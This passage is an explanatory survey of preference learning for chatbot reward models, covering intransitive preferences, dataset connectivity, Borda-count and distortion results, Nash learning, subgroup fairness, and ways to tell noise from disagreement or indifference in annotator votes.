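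Fitting a single score to win–loss data isn't guaranteed to recover the part of people's preferences that does behave like a score, even if every pair is equally common. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) explain why in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. They split the log odds into a part that comes from differences between scores and a part that goes round in cycles. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a cycle adds 2 to the log odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A. A then beats B 95.3% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A and C each beat the other half the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry gaps are 0.67 instead of 1, because the logistic function flattens out at high probabilities. Okahara and colleagues' model estimates the two parts separately, and they applied it to records of which animals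 dominate which.

### Connectivity and margin

Even if a score exists, some datasets are much better than others for learning it. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the difference to two quantities they call margin and connectivity.

The margin is the difference between two responses' true scores. An estimate of the margin puts the responses in the right order as long as its error is smaller than the margin. If two responses are 2 points apart, an error of 1 point won't change their order, but it could reverse the order of two responses 0.1 points apart.

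Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons cover the distinctions that matter in testing. It compares two candidate score functions by the average squared difference between the score gaps they predict, calculated once over the training pairs and once over the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the training average to the test average that any two candidate functions can produce. If it is close to zero, two functions can predict almost the same gaps on the training pairs and very different gaps on the test pairs.

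When each response has its own free score, connectivity is zero if the responses fall into groups that nobody has compared with each other, and low if comparisons between groups are rare. If only one comparison in a thousand links two groups, unlimited data would still identify every score, but in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons the estimated gap between the groups would depend on about ten comparisons.

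In the artificial data, connectivity was highest when the losing responses were a fairly even mixture and fell to almost nothing when they were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the losing responses to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

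Pukdee and colleagues also compared four real datasets. For each dataset, they trained a simple scoring layer on 10,000 pairs, on top of a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four scoring layers on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, after relabelling those pairs with another reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
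|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, so the model learns less about general instructions from their pairs. SHP beat both despite its smaller margins, so margins alone can't explain the results. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity.

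This is modest evidence. Two explanatory quantities can fairly easily account for the order of four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The margins also come from the trained models, since nobody knows the true margins. Connectivity would be 1 by definition if training and test pairs came from exactly the same distribution, yet the estimate for UltraFeedback tested on UltraFeedback was about 0.0009. The figures may be useful for comparing datasets, but it would be a mistake to read much into their absolute size.

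### Responses that share a representation

A reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the score from that. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score, so the model cannot score every response independently. The embedding usually comes from a pretrained language model, so the choice of that model affects what the reward model can learn.

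In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from merging responses that people treat differently. The agreement cost is the loss that remains because no score can reproduce the choice probabilities, even after they are averaged over the merged responses.

The same 2/3 cycle illustrates this. Suppose the embedding merges A and C. B loses to A two thirds of the time and beats C two thirds of the time, so on average it wins half its comparisons with the merged pair. Equal scores fit these averages exactly, so the agreement loss is zero, while the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison. A richer embedding that separates A from C removes the embedding loss, but the scores must now fit the full cycle. The best fit still gives A, B and C equal scores, and the agreement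 loss rises to 0.057, leaving the total unchanged.

Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they made the embedding more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they conclude that a more detailed embedding can make a reward model worse.

People's preferences alone don't force this trade-off in the total loss. A richer embedding contains everything in the simpler one, so a scoring layer that can use any function of it can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before. With unlimited data and perfect training, the lowest achievable loss therefore can't rise. Where the total did rise, the likely cause is how the scores were fitted or restricted. The practical advice may still be sound, because real engineers have limited data and imperfect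 training.

Dong and colleagues also consider repeated rounds in which the system refits the reward model and shifts towards responses with higher scores. They prove that this process isn't guaranteed to reduce either source of loss. It can settle only when every response still in the data has the same score, so the scores can no longer be used to rank them.

### How often real preferences break the rule

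People's choices can violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 2/3. These choices rank A above B and B above C, but the scores that fit the first two probabilities predict 4/5 for the third. A cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity, a much weaker condition that requires A to beat C at least half the time whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time.

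The largest study so far, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), finds the milder kind of violation in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, which gives each chatbot one score. Votes between related chatbots were more lopsided than the scores implied. The log odds were 1.37 times the predicted size between versions of the same model, 1.26 times between different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times between other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against common opponents implied 60.3%.

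A plausible reason is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters can concentrate on the few differences. This conflicts with a usual justification for the Bradley–Terry model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes that justification, which assumes that each response has a fixed utility, that annotators add their own biases, and that the difference between the biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. If two chatbots are nearly identical, a voter's bias for one is largely a bias for the other, so the difference varies less than it would for dissimilar chatbots.

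Bakshi and colleagues found little sign that cycles matter in these votes. Models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than plain scores did. Correcting for related chatbots barely changed the leaderboard's order, though it changed the odds between them. Whether the same effect occurs in reward models is unresolved, because they score an answer to a particular prompt rather than a chatbot across many prompts.

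*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested a smaller set of Arena data, with 15,001 decisive votes on 32 chatbots, and rejected at the 1% level the hypothesis that a single set of scores had produced the results. The test detects log odds that don't sum to zero around a loop of chatbots, which can happen without any majority cycle. Pooling votes across different kinds of prompts can also cause this, because one chatbot may be better at coding and another at poetry.

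Counts of actual cycles are harder to interpret. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had AI models judge long answers to questions, and found cycles in 4.7% of the triples it could test for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates don't show how often people's preferences cycle, because the judges were AI systems. A cycle based on one judgement per pair also doesn't prove that the judge has a stable cyclic preference. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, and one who found the three answers almost equally good would come close to that.

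Some datasets contain cycles because researchers put them there. For example, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles by comparing one pair of answers on honesty and the next on helpfulness. This shows how a cycle could arise, but not how common cycles are.

Finding no cycles doesn't prove transitivity either. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that the usual tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset will often pass. Toyoda's test assumes intransitivity, and the data have to rule out every cycle. But it needs the same number of votes on every pair, and the simulations used between 100 and 900 votes per pair. It can't be used on a dataset with one vote on each of a few pairs of answers per prompt.

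How much harm a cycle does depends on which responses are in it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that one response can beat every other even when there is a cycle among the rest. Suppose a fourth answer, D, beats each of A, B and C 90% of the time, while those three still form the 2/3 cycle. If every pair is equally common, the best-fitting scores put D well above the other three, which tie. An engineer who wants only the best answer can still identify it from the scores. But if D is unavailable, the scores give no reason to choose C over A, even though people prefer C two times out of three.

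## Comparisons pooled from users who disagree

A single score may not fit pooled comparisons, even when each rater is consistent, because raters want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of "hidden context", their term for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, and facts that only the rater could see.

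Suppose a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from high school students. Among other things, the company asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the students are well off and would rather see something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This helps most students slightly but badly hurts the poorer ones, who need the information to work out how to pay for college.

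Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 from seeing the information and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 9. Showing it is then worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 on average, but if every student votes for what is better for them, 80% vote against showing it. If the poorer students gained only 1, the average would be −0.6 and the votes would be the same.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

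Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single score fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another drawn from those it is compared with. The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Suppose researchers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same pool. The predicted win rate of a response with score s is then its average Bradley–Terry chance of beating a response from the pool. This is the same function of s for every response, and it rises with s, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to Zermelo. They add that the order carries over to the chatbot, because training raises a response's probability,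 relative to the starting model, by more when its Borda count is higher.

If people always choose what they value more, a response's Borda count is the average of the percentiles people give it, where each person's percentile is the share of the pool they rank below that response. A student who desperately needs the grant information and one who mildly prefers it to everything else both rank it first, so they contribute equally to its Borda count.

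Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under a mild further condition, averaging percentiles ranks responses in the same order as averaging utilities when people's deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. In the admissions example the distributions are not the same, because students disagree much more about the grant than about other content. The two orders can differ even when, in every pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility.

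The theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that if a reward model scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, it can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. The same weights determine every score, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

### An early test with two sets of instructions

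Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on the whole dataset isn't given the instruction the rater was following. The researchers used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

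| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the helpfulness and lost much of the caution. Almost any way of blending the two standards would give a result in between, so this test doesn't single out the Borda count. In a more specific, artificial test, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at their own number, but above 0.8, half the users valued them at twice their number and the other half at 0. The top option has the highest average utility, 1, but its Borda count is only about 0.55, the same as that of an option worth 0.45 to everyone.

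The researchers also trained models that gave each response a range of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the prompt and response explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the pooled data, which suggests that the model's score ranges reflected the missing instruction. Ranking responses by a score near the bottom of the range cut the preference for harmful answers to 13.4% in the best case, with little loss of helpfulness.

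The size of these ranges depends heavily on assumptions. Assuming a different shape for the ranges changed the same three figures to 63%, 53% and 41%. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues later proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that methods that minimise an average loss over the records, as most practical methods do, cannot in general recover the variance between users from anonymous comparisons.

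### Why one vote per person hides the average

Letting people make mistakes does not solve the problem. Suppose each person i follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities uᵢ, and contributes one anonymous comparison. Unlimited data then reveal

the average over people of σ(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)),

where σ is the logistic function. Average utility depends instead on the average of uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B). The logistic function is curved, so one average does not determine the other, and they can even point in opposite directions.

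| Population | Average of A minus B | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers B by 0.41 | −0.41 | 40% |
| 20% prefer A by 10, and 80% prefer B by 1.1 | +1.12 | 40% |

In the divided population, the minority votes for A almost every time. If their preference were half as strong, the average gap would fall by 1, but the share of votes for A would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues point out that one could calculate the average from the votes if the chance of choosing A rose linearly with the gap. This can't hold for gaps of every size, because a probability can't exceed one.

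Shirali and colleagues prove a stronger result by diluting the population. If all the utilities in any group of users are multiplied by 100, and 99 completely indifferent people are added for each user, the average utility of every response stays the same, but at least 99% of the votes are now random. More dilution brings the votes closer to pure chance, whichever response is best on average. So no method can guarantee to rank responses by average utility more reliably than guessing if the number of votes it needs may depend only on those averages.

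Asking the same person several questions, or asking for three-way rankings, can recover some of the missing information.

### How the choice of comparisons can pick the winner

A learner that can't recover average utility still produces a ranking, and that ranking can depend on which responses the researchers happened to include. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses.

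| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average, but it beats response 1 in only 50.2% of pooled comparisons, because each type almost always votes for its own favourite. Against response 3, response 1 wins 57.5% of the time and response 2 only 52.0%, although response 2 has the larger average lead over response 3. Type B strongly prefers response 2 to response 3, but the strength of that preference can't raise response 2's share of type B's votes above 100%.

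Every extra comparison with response 3 therefore helps response 1. In the next table, responses 1 and 2 are equally common, and a response drawn against itself counts as a tie.

| Response 3's share of the sample | Borda count of response 1 | Borda count of response 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.05% | 50.14% | Response 2 |
| 4% | 50.20% | 50.18% | Response 1 |
| One third | 52.43% | 50.75% | Response 1 |

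The reversal between 2% and 4% happens with unlimited data and every pair present. The scores near the reversal are almost equal, so the trained chatbot would hardly favour either response. The last row is more worrying because an even sample, which is an obvious choice, gives response 1 a clear lead. The ranking also depends on how carefully people choose. If everyone's choices became noisier, so that a gap of 2 had the effect that a gap of 1 has now, an even sample would put response 2 first.

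Samples of chatbot responses are likely to be uneven. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model often produces many paraphrases of one answer, so the number of near-copies in the pool may reflect how the model writes more than what people want. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others in the pool, but someone has to decide when two responses count as similar.

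Shirali and colleagues tested how often real opinions are this sensitive, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer, then calculated the Borda counts under different samples of answers. Changing the sample could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, moving 23% of the sample from some answers to others was enough to alter the ranking. The respondents never compared answers in pairs, so the figures rely on an assumed model of how they would have voted.

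### How much average utility a method can lose

A method may do fairly well without identifying the best response. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a method's distortion to measure the possible loss. Distortion is the highest average utility that any available policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

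Gölz and colleagues assume that users' utilities run from 0 to 1 and that all users follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same sensitivity β. They call β a temperature, although a higher β makes choices less random.

Some loss is unavoidable when each user supplies one comparison. Let β be 5, and suppose 19.9% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80.1% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Votes then split evenly on every pair of responses, so they can't identify the special one. Its average utility is 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 average of every other response. If there are many responses, a learner will almost certainly choose one of the others.

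Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. This is the steepness of the choice curve at a gap of zero divided by its average steepness between gaps of 0 and 1. The more the curve flattens, the more a strong preference can hide behind a few votes.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It predicts which of two responses people would choose, instead of fitting scores, and then looks for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. With a fixed list of responses and no limit on how far the chatbot can drift from its starting model, the result is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for choosing among the responses. If one response beats every other, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier 2/3 cycle among A, B and C, it picks each response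 a third of the time. In Shirali and colleagues' example, it always picks response 2, however common response 3 is in the sample.

The guarantee follows because the lottery must at least tie with the policy that has the highest average utility. When two options tie in votes, their average utilities can differ by at most the factor given by the curve. Standard training with no drift penalty picks the Borda winner instead, and the best upper bound Gölz and colleagues prove for this method is the square of that factor.

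| β | Chance of choosing a response that is better by 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true figure for standard training lies between the last two columns. For large β it is at least about β, twice the figure for Nash learning. These are worst cases, and either method may do better in a particular population. The guarantees also disappear as people become more consistent. In the admissions example, students always vote for what is better for them, so β is effectively infinite, and a maximal lottery would never show the grant information either.

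### When the chatbot must stay close to its starting model

Limiting drift from the starting model can make standard training much worse. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' example with β = 5, 97% of users value response X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. The starting model almost never gives Z, and the limit stops training from making Z common, which effectively leaves X and Y. Users value X at 0.19 on average and Y at 0.03.

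Now suppose nearly all the comparisons in the dataset involve Z. The scores of X and Y then depend on how often each beats Z. X does so 3.2% of the time and Y 3.6%, so standard training prefers Y, although X is more than six times as good on average and would beat Y in 71% of direct comparisons. Nash learning uses those direct comparisons and picks X. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss from standard training can grow exponentially with β in such cases, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee.

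*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Haghtalab, with the earlier distortion paper, partly defends standard training. It studies a version that clips the fitted scores so that extreme values have less influence. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) summarises the main bound as showing that distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning, if researchers draw both responses in each comparison from the starting model. If the comparisons come from elsewhere, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that some loss is unavoidable but stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

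The defence covers a common arrangement in which people rank responses from the model being trained, as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did. An engineer who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses has more reason to worry.

### Groups within the population

A policy can have a high average utility and still serve some groups badly. Brodkey and colleagues consider chatbots that have some information about each user, such as age or settings, and can use it to vary their responses. Their method learns a lottery for each group and gives a user who belongs to several groups a weighted mixture of lotteries. As comparisons accumulate, its distortion within every group approaches a level no higher than the best possible guarantee for a whole population, even when the groups overlap and each user supplies only one comparison.

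The researchers tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The learner saw one simulated comparison per person, along with details such as their age, gender and coffee expertise. The researchers used ratings from other people to measure distortion in the group that fared worst. It was 1.08 for their method, 1.28 for Nash learning across the whole population, and 1.12 for picking a coffee at random. Learning a single policy from everyone did better on average than picking at random, but it left some groups worse off.

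The simulated voters never made mistakes, so the theory guaranteed nothing here, but the method still did well. However, the researchers chose the groups, partly by using a held-out sample of the ratings to find groups with unusual tastes. The method helps only if someone knows in advance which groups matter and can tell who belongs to them.

Without that knowledge, a model can fit the pooled votes well but each subgroup poorly. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, simulates two subgroups with opposite preferences over five attributes. The preferences cancelled out when pooled, so the fitted model's weights were close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled votes but between 0.06 and 0.07 within the subgroups. In another simulation, the ratio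 of subgroup error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups grew further apart.

The researchers built the opposition into these simulations, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is in real data. The paper proposes that anyone who claims to align a model with diverse users should disclose who the subgroups are, how well the model predicts each one, how much the data leave undetermined, and how much the results depend on the assumed mixture of subgroups.

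### What an average of utilities requires

Average utility has been the standard so far, but that choice is disputable. Averaging requires measuring everyone's utility in a common unit, so that a gain of 2 for one person counts as twice a gain of 1 for another. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) lists a common unit among the requirements for any reasonable rule for combining people's utilities into a measure of how well society is doing, and credits the point to the economist Kenneth Arrow.

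People's choices do not reveal a common unit for measuring how strongly they prefer one option to another. Suppose one user prefers A to B by 1 and another prefers B to A by 1, but the first reads carefully and has a sensitivity of 3, while the second has a sensitivity of 1. A learner that sets everyone's sensitivity to 1 will recover gaps of 3 and −1. Their average is 1 in favour of A, although the true average is zero. Averaging fitted scores therefore gives careful raters more influence.

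Economists sometimes use an outside yardstick, such as money, to compare the strength of people's preferences, but the result can depend on the yardstick. Suppose one student would pay $50 or give up an hour to avoid the grant information, and another would pay $20 or give up five hours to get it. The assistant should leave the information out if we measure in dollars but include it if we measure in hours. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) finds that when people share several yardsticks, there may be several equally justifiable utilitarian rankings.

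Shirali and colleagues nevertheless argue that the average is the natural target. They reason that even if researchers knew how each type of user chooses, this would fix each type's rewards only up to a constant, so a sensible way of combining the types should give the same ranking whatever the constants are. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards meet this requirement. They favour weighting all users equally because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

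Their earlier example shows how other rules fail. Suppose we compare responses by the lower of the two types' values and choose the response where it is highest. The lower values are 3, 1 and 4, so response 3 wins. If we add 10 to all of type A's values, the lower values become 3, 9 and 4, and response 2 wins. The averages all rise by 5, so their order stays the same.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because it assumes a fixed unit. If we double type A's values and halve that type's sensitivity, type A's choices also stay the same, but the averages become 7.5, 5.5 and 6, so response 1 now scores higher than response 2. The average passes the test only because Shirali and colleagues assume that everyone has the same known sensitivity. A researcher willing to assume a unit could also assume a zero point, for example by giving a refusal to answer a value of 0 for everyone, and then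 the rule that favours the less satisfied type would be well defined too. Even a well-defined target may be impossible to recover from anonymous votes, since they don't show how each type chooses.

### Targets that the votes do identify

The Borda count and the maximal lottery don't require comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences. Both depend only on how often each response beats each of the others, so unlimited votes on every pair identify them (in rare cases of ties, there may be several maximal lotteries). For the Borda count, someone must also specify the pool of responses, as Shirali and colleagues' example shows.

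That makes them easier to learn, but we still need an argument that they are worth having. Shirali and colleagues describe a response that 90% of users slightly prefer to the alternative, gaining 0.5 in utility, while the other 10% find it offensive and lose 10.5. The response wins 56% of the votes, so both rules choose it, even though its average utility is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the alternative.

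Another of their examples is harder to judge. Three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3% of votes, so it wins under both rules. Shirali and colleagues present this as a drawback of the Borda count, which they say promotes mediocrity. But the medium summary gives every group something, while a long one would give two of the three groups nothing. Halpern and colleagues describe both sides of this old argument, that the Borda count tends to find a compromise no group strongly objects to and that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

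Ignoring intensity can also protect people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A system that asked users how strongly they felt would also give them a reason to exaggerate. Under the Borda count, users can still gain by voting dishonestly, since they can help a favourite by voting for a third answer over its closest rival, even when they think the rival is better.

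Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of target as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They also advise against treating a trained chatbot as evidence of what a population values, even when its designers chose the average as the target and estimated it correctly.

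## An evenly split vote that could be noise, division or no opinion

Suppose a company asks 1,000 people to choose between two wedding toasts written by a chatbot, one funny and one sentimental. Each person votes once, anonymously, and each toast gets 500 votes. The company doesn't know why the vote was even, and collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't help it find out.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would each split evenly. In the first, everyone has a preference when they vote, but it is determined by chance and could be different next time. In the second, half the people always prefer the funny toast and half always prefer the sentimental one. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form has no button for saying so and people click at random.

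| Population | Single forced votes | Same person, asked twice, gives different answers | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Division | 50–50 | 0% | 0% |
| No opinion | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

The company can average out noise. If people are divided, it should offer different toasts to different users, and if they have no opinion, it may need to ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the company can't reliably choose among these responses from the votes alone. If two populations produce the same votes but require different actions, any rule based only on those votes picks the wrong action at least half the time in at least one of them.

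### Which explanations fit the same votes

Real populations can mix all three. To measure the mixture, take one person and let m be the chance that they prefer the funny toast minus the chance that they prefer the sentimental one. Let a be the chance that they have no preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

- The average direction, μ, is the mean of m. It runs from −1 to 1, and the funny toast's share of the vote is (1 + μ)/2.
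- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across people. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same tendency, to 1, when two equal camps never waver.
- The share without a preference, α, is the mean of a.

If people without a preference click at random, unlimited single votes identify μ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

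These limits arise because someone who has no preference 30% of the time can't lean either way by more than 0.7. Averaging this restriction over everyone gives both inequalities. Saravanan and colleagues also construct a population for every combination inside the limits, so no other analysis of the votes could narrow them. The limits don't depend on the Bradley–Terry model or any other kind of score.

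For an even split, μ is 0 and the only restriction is that α and τ add up to no more than 1. For a 70–30 vote, μ is 0.4, so up to 60% of people could have no preference, and persistent disagreement could be anything up to 0.84. The range shrinks as the vote becomes more lopsided, but it disappears only when the vote is unanimous.

### Asking the same person twice

Persistent disagreement becomes identifiable if some people answer the same question twice. If their two answers are independent apart from their stable tendency,

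τ = 2 × (chance that two different people disagree − chance that one person's two answers disagree).

People who waver will disagree with their own earlier answers about as often as they disagree with other people's, whereas people with firm views never change their answers, so any disagreement between them must come from a stable difference.

Suppose two people disagree about the toasts 50% of the time, while the same person asked twice gives different answers 10% of the time. Persistent disagreement is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the company can rule out both pure noise and a complete lack of opinion.

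The repeated answers still don't show exactly what the population looks like. Perhaps 80% of people belong to two equal camps that never waver and the other 20% choose at random. Or perhaps everyone belongs to one of two equal camps and picks their favourite 94.7% of the time. In both cases the vote splits 50–50 and 10% of people change their answer when asked again. The share without a preference could therefore be anywhere from zero to 20%.

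The value of 0.8 is easy to read as a percentage of the disagreement because the vote was even. With a 70–30 vote, two people disagree only 42% of the time. If the same person still gave different answers 10% of the time, τ would be 0.64, about three quarters of the maximum of 0.84 for that split.

How many people must answer twice depends on what the company wants to know. By the guarantees that Saravanan and colleagues prove, the company can choose the right action for one pair of toasts with 95% confidence if it has about 61,000 single votes, 15,000 people asked twice and 960 answers with abstention allowed. This assumes that τ and α are each at least 0.1 from the cut-offs between actions. Smaller samples may also be enough. In the example above, asking 400 people twice would give an estimate of the 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.03.

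Few datasets have even 400 people judging one pair, but the formula also holds for averages over many pairs. An engineer who only wants to measure persistent disagreement across a whole dataset could ask two people about each pair, and ask one of them again later.

People can disagree persistently because they interpret a question differently, even when they share the same values. Half may have imagined a formal wedding and the other half a party among friends. Their answers would be stable, but the fix would be to describe the wedding in the question.

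### Letting people abstain

If the company adds a "no preference" button, it can identify α directly as the share of people who press it. The difference between the shares choosing each toast gives μ. If 30% abstain and the others split evenly, persistent disagreement could still be anything from 0 to 0.7. The company needs to both repeat questions and let people abstain to identify all three quantities.

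Saravanan and colleagues tested this in simulations where the right action for each pair was to average, personalise or ask again. A rule that used only single votes did little better than guessing. Adding repeated questions made it possible to detect persistent disagreement, and adding abstention made it possible to detect a lack of preference, but the rule needed both to identify all three actions reliably. The simulated people met every assumption of the theory, so the results confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about real annotators.

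People may press the same button for different reasons. One person may find the two toasts equally good, while another thinks one is funnier and the other kinder, and sees no sensible way to weigh humor against kindness. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would show what share of people hold each view.

The abstention rate also doesn't show whether the same 30% of people would abstain every time or everyone would abstain 30% of the time. Asking the same people twice with the button available distinguishes these cases. It also shows whether people who abstain more often tend to favour one of the toasts when they do choose.

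### When repeated answers are not independent

The repeated-question method fails if people remember what they said. Suppose everyone chooses at random the first time. The second time, 80% of them repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, and the rest choose at random again. People then change their answers 10% of the time, and the formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.8. The true value is 0, but the data are identical to those in the earlier example.

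Waiting longer and asking other questions in between should weaken people's memories, but it also gives them time to change their minds. If two firm camps each lost 10% of their members to the other between the two occasions, the formula would again give 0.8, even though everyone was certain both times. Whether to call that noise depends on how long a view must last to count as stable. The method also assumes that people have stable tendencies, which is doubtful for many annotators.

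Some violations are detectable. Persistent disagreement can't be negative, so if people disagree with themselves more often than with each other, an assumption must be wrong. This could happen if many of them always click the left-hand toast and the company swaps the toasts' positions the second time. Memory pushes the estimate upwards, so this check can't detect it.

### When forced answers are not fair coin flips

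So far, people without a preference have clicked either toast equally often. This assumption helps the company, because such people then add nothing to either side's lead. If they favour one toast, the observed lead is

μ + cα,

where c is the chance that someone without a preference clicks the funny toast minus the chance that they click the sentimental one. If 40% have no preference and click the funny toast three times in four, c is 0.5 and they add 0.2 to its lead. A population with no average preference would then vote 60–40 for the funny toast.

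If the company doesn't know c, it can't identify even the average direction. Suppose half the people prefer the funny toast and the other half have no preference but always click the sentimental one because it is longer. The vote is 50–50, although nobody prefers the sentimental toast. According to Saravanan and colleagues' analysis, an even vote is compatible with any μ between −0.5 and 0.5 when c is unknown.

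Asking twice makes the problem worse in this example. Nobody changes their answer, so the formula gives a persistent disagreement of 1, as if there were two firm camps, when the true value is 0.25. A "no preference" button would reveal the mistake, because half the people would press it and everyone else would choose the funny toast.

Showing the toasts in a random order each time keeps a habit of clicking one side of the screen from consistently favoring one toast, but it doesn't correct for a habit of clicking the longer one. Annotators also have to use the abstain button honestly. One in a hurry may press it to skip a difficult question, and another may choose a toast because having no opinion feels like failing the task.

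### Choosing among three responses

The company can know that people are divided without knowing how strongly each side feels. To find the response with the highest average utility, it needs people's utilities, which it can't generally infer from one anonymous comparison per person, as Shirali and colleagues showed. One remedy is to give each person more options to compare.

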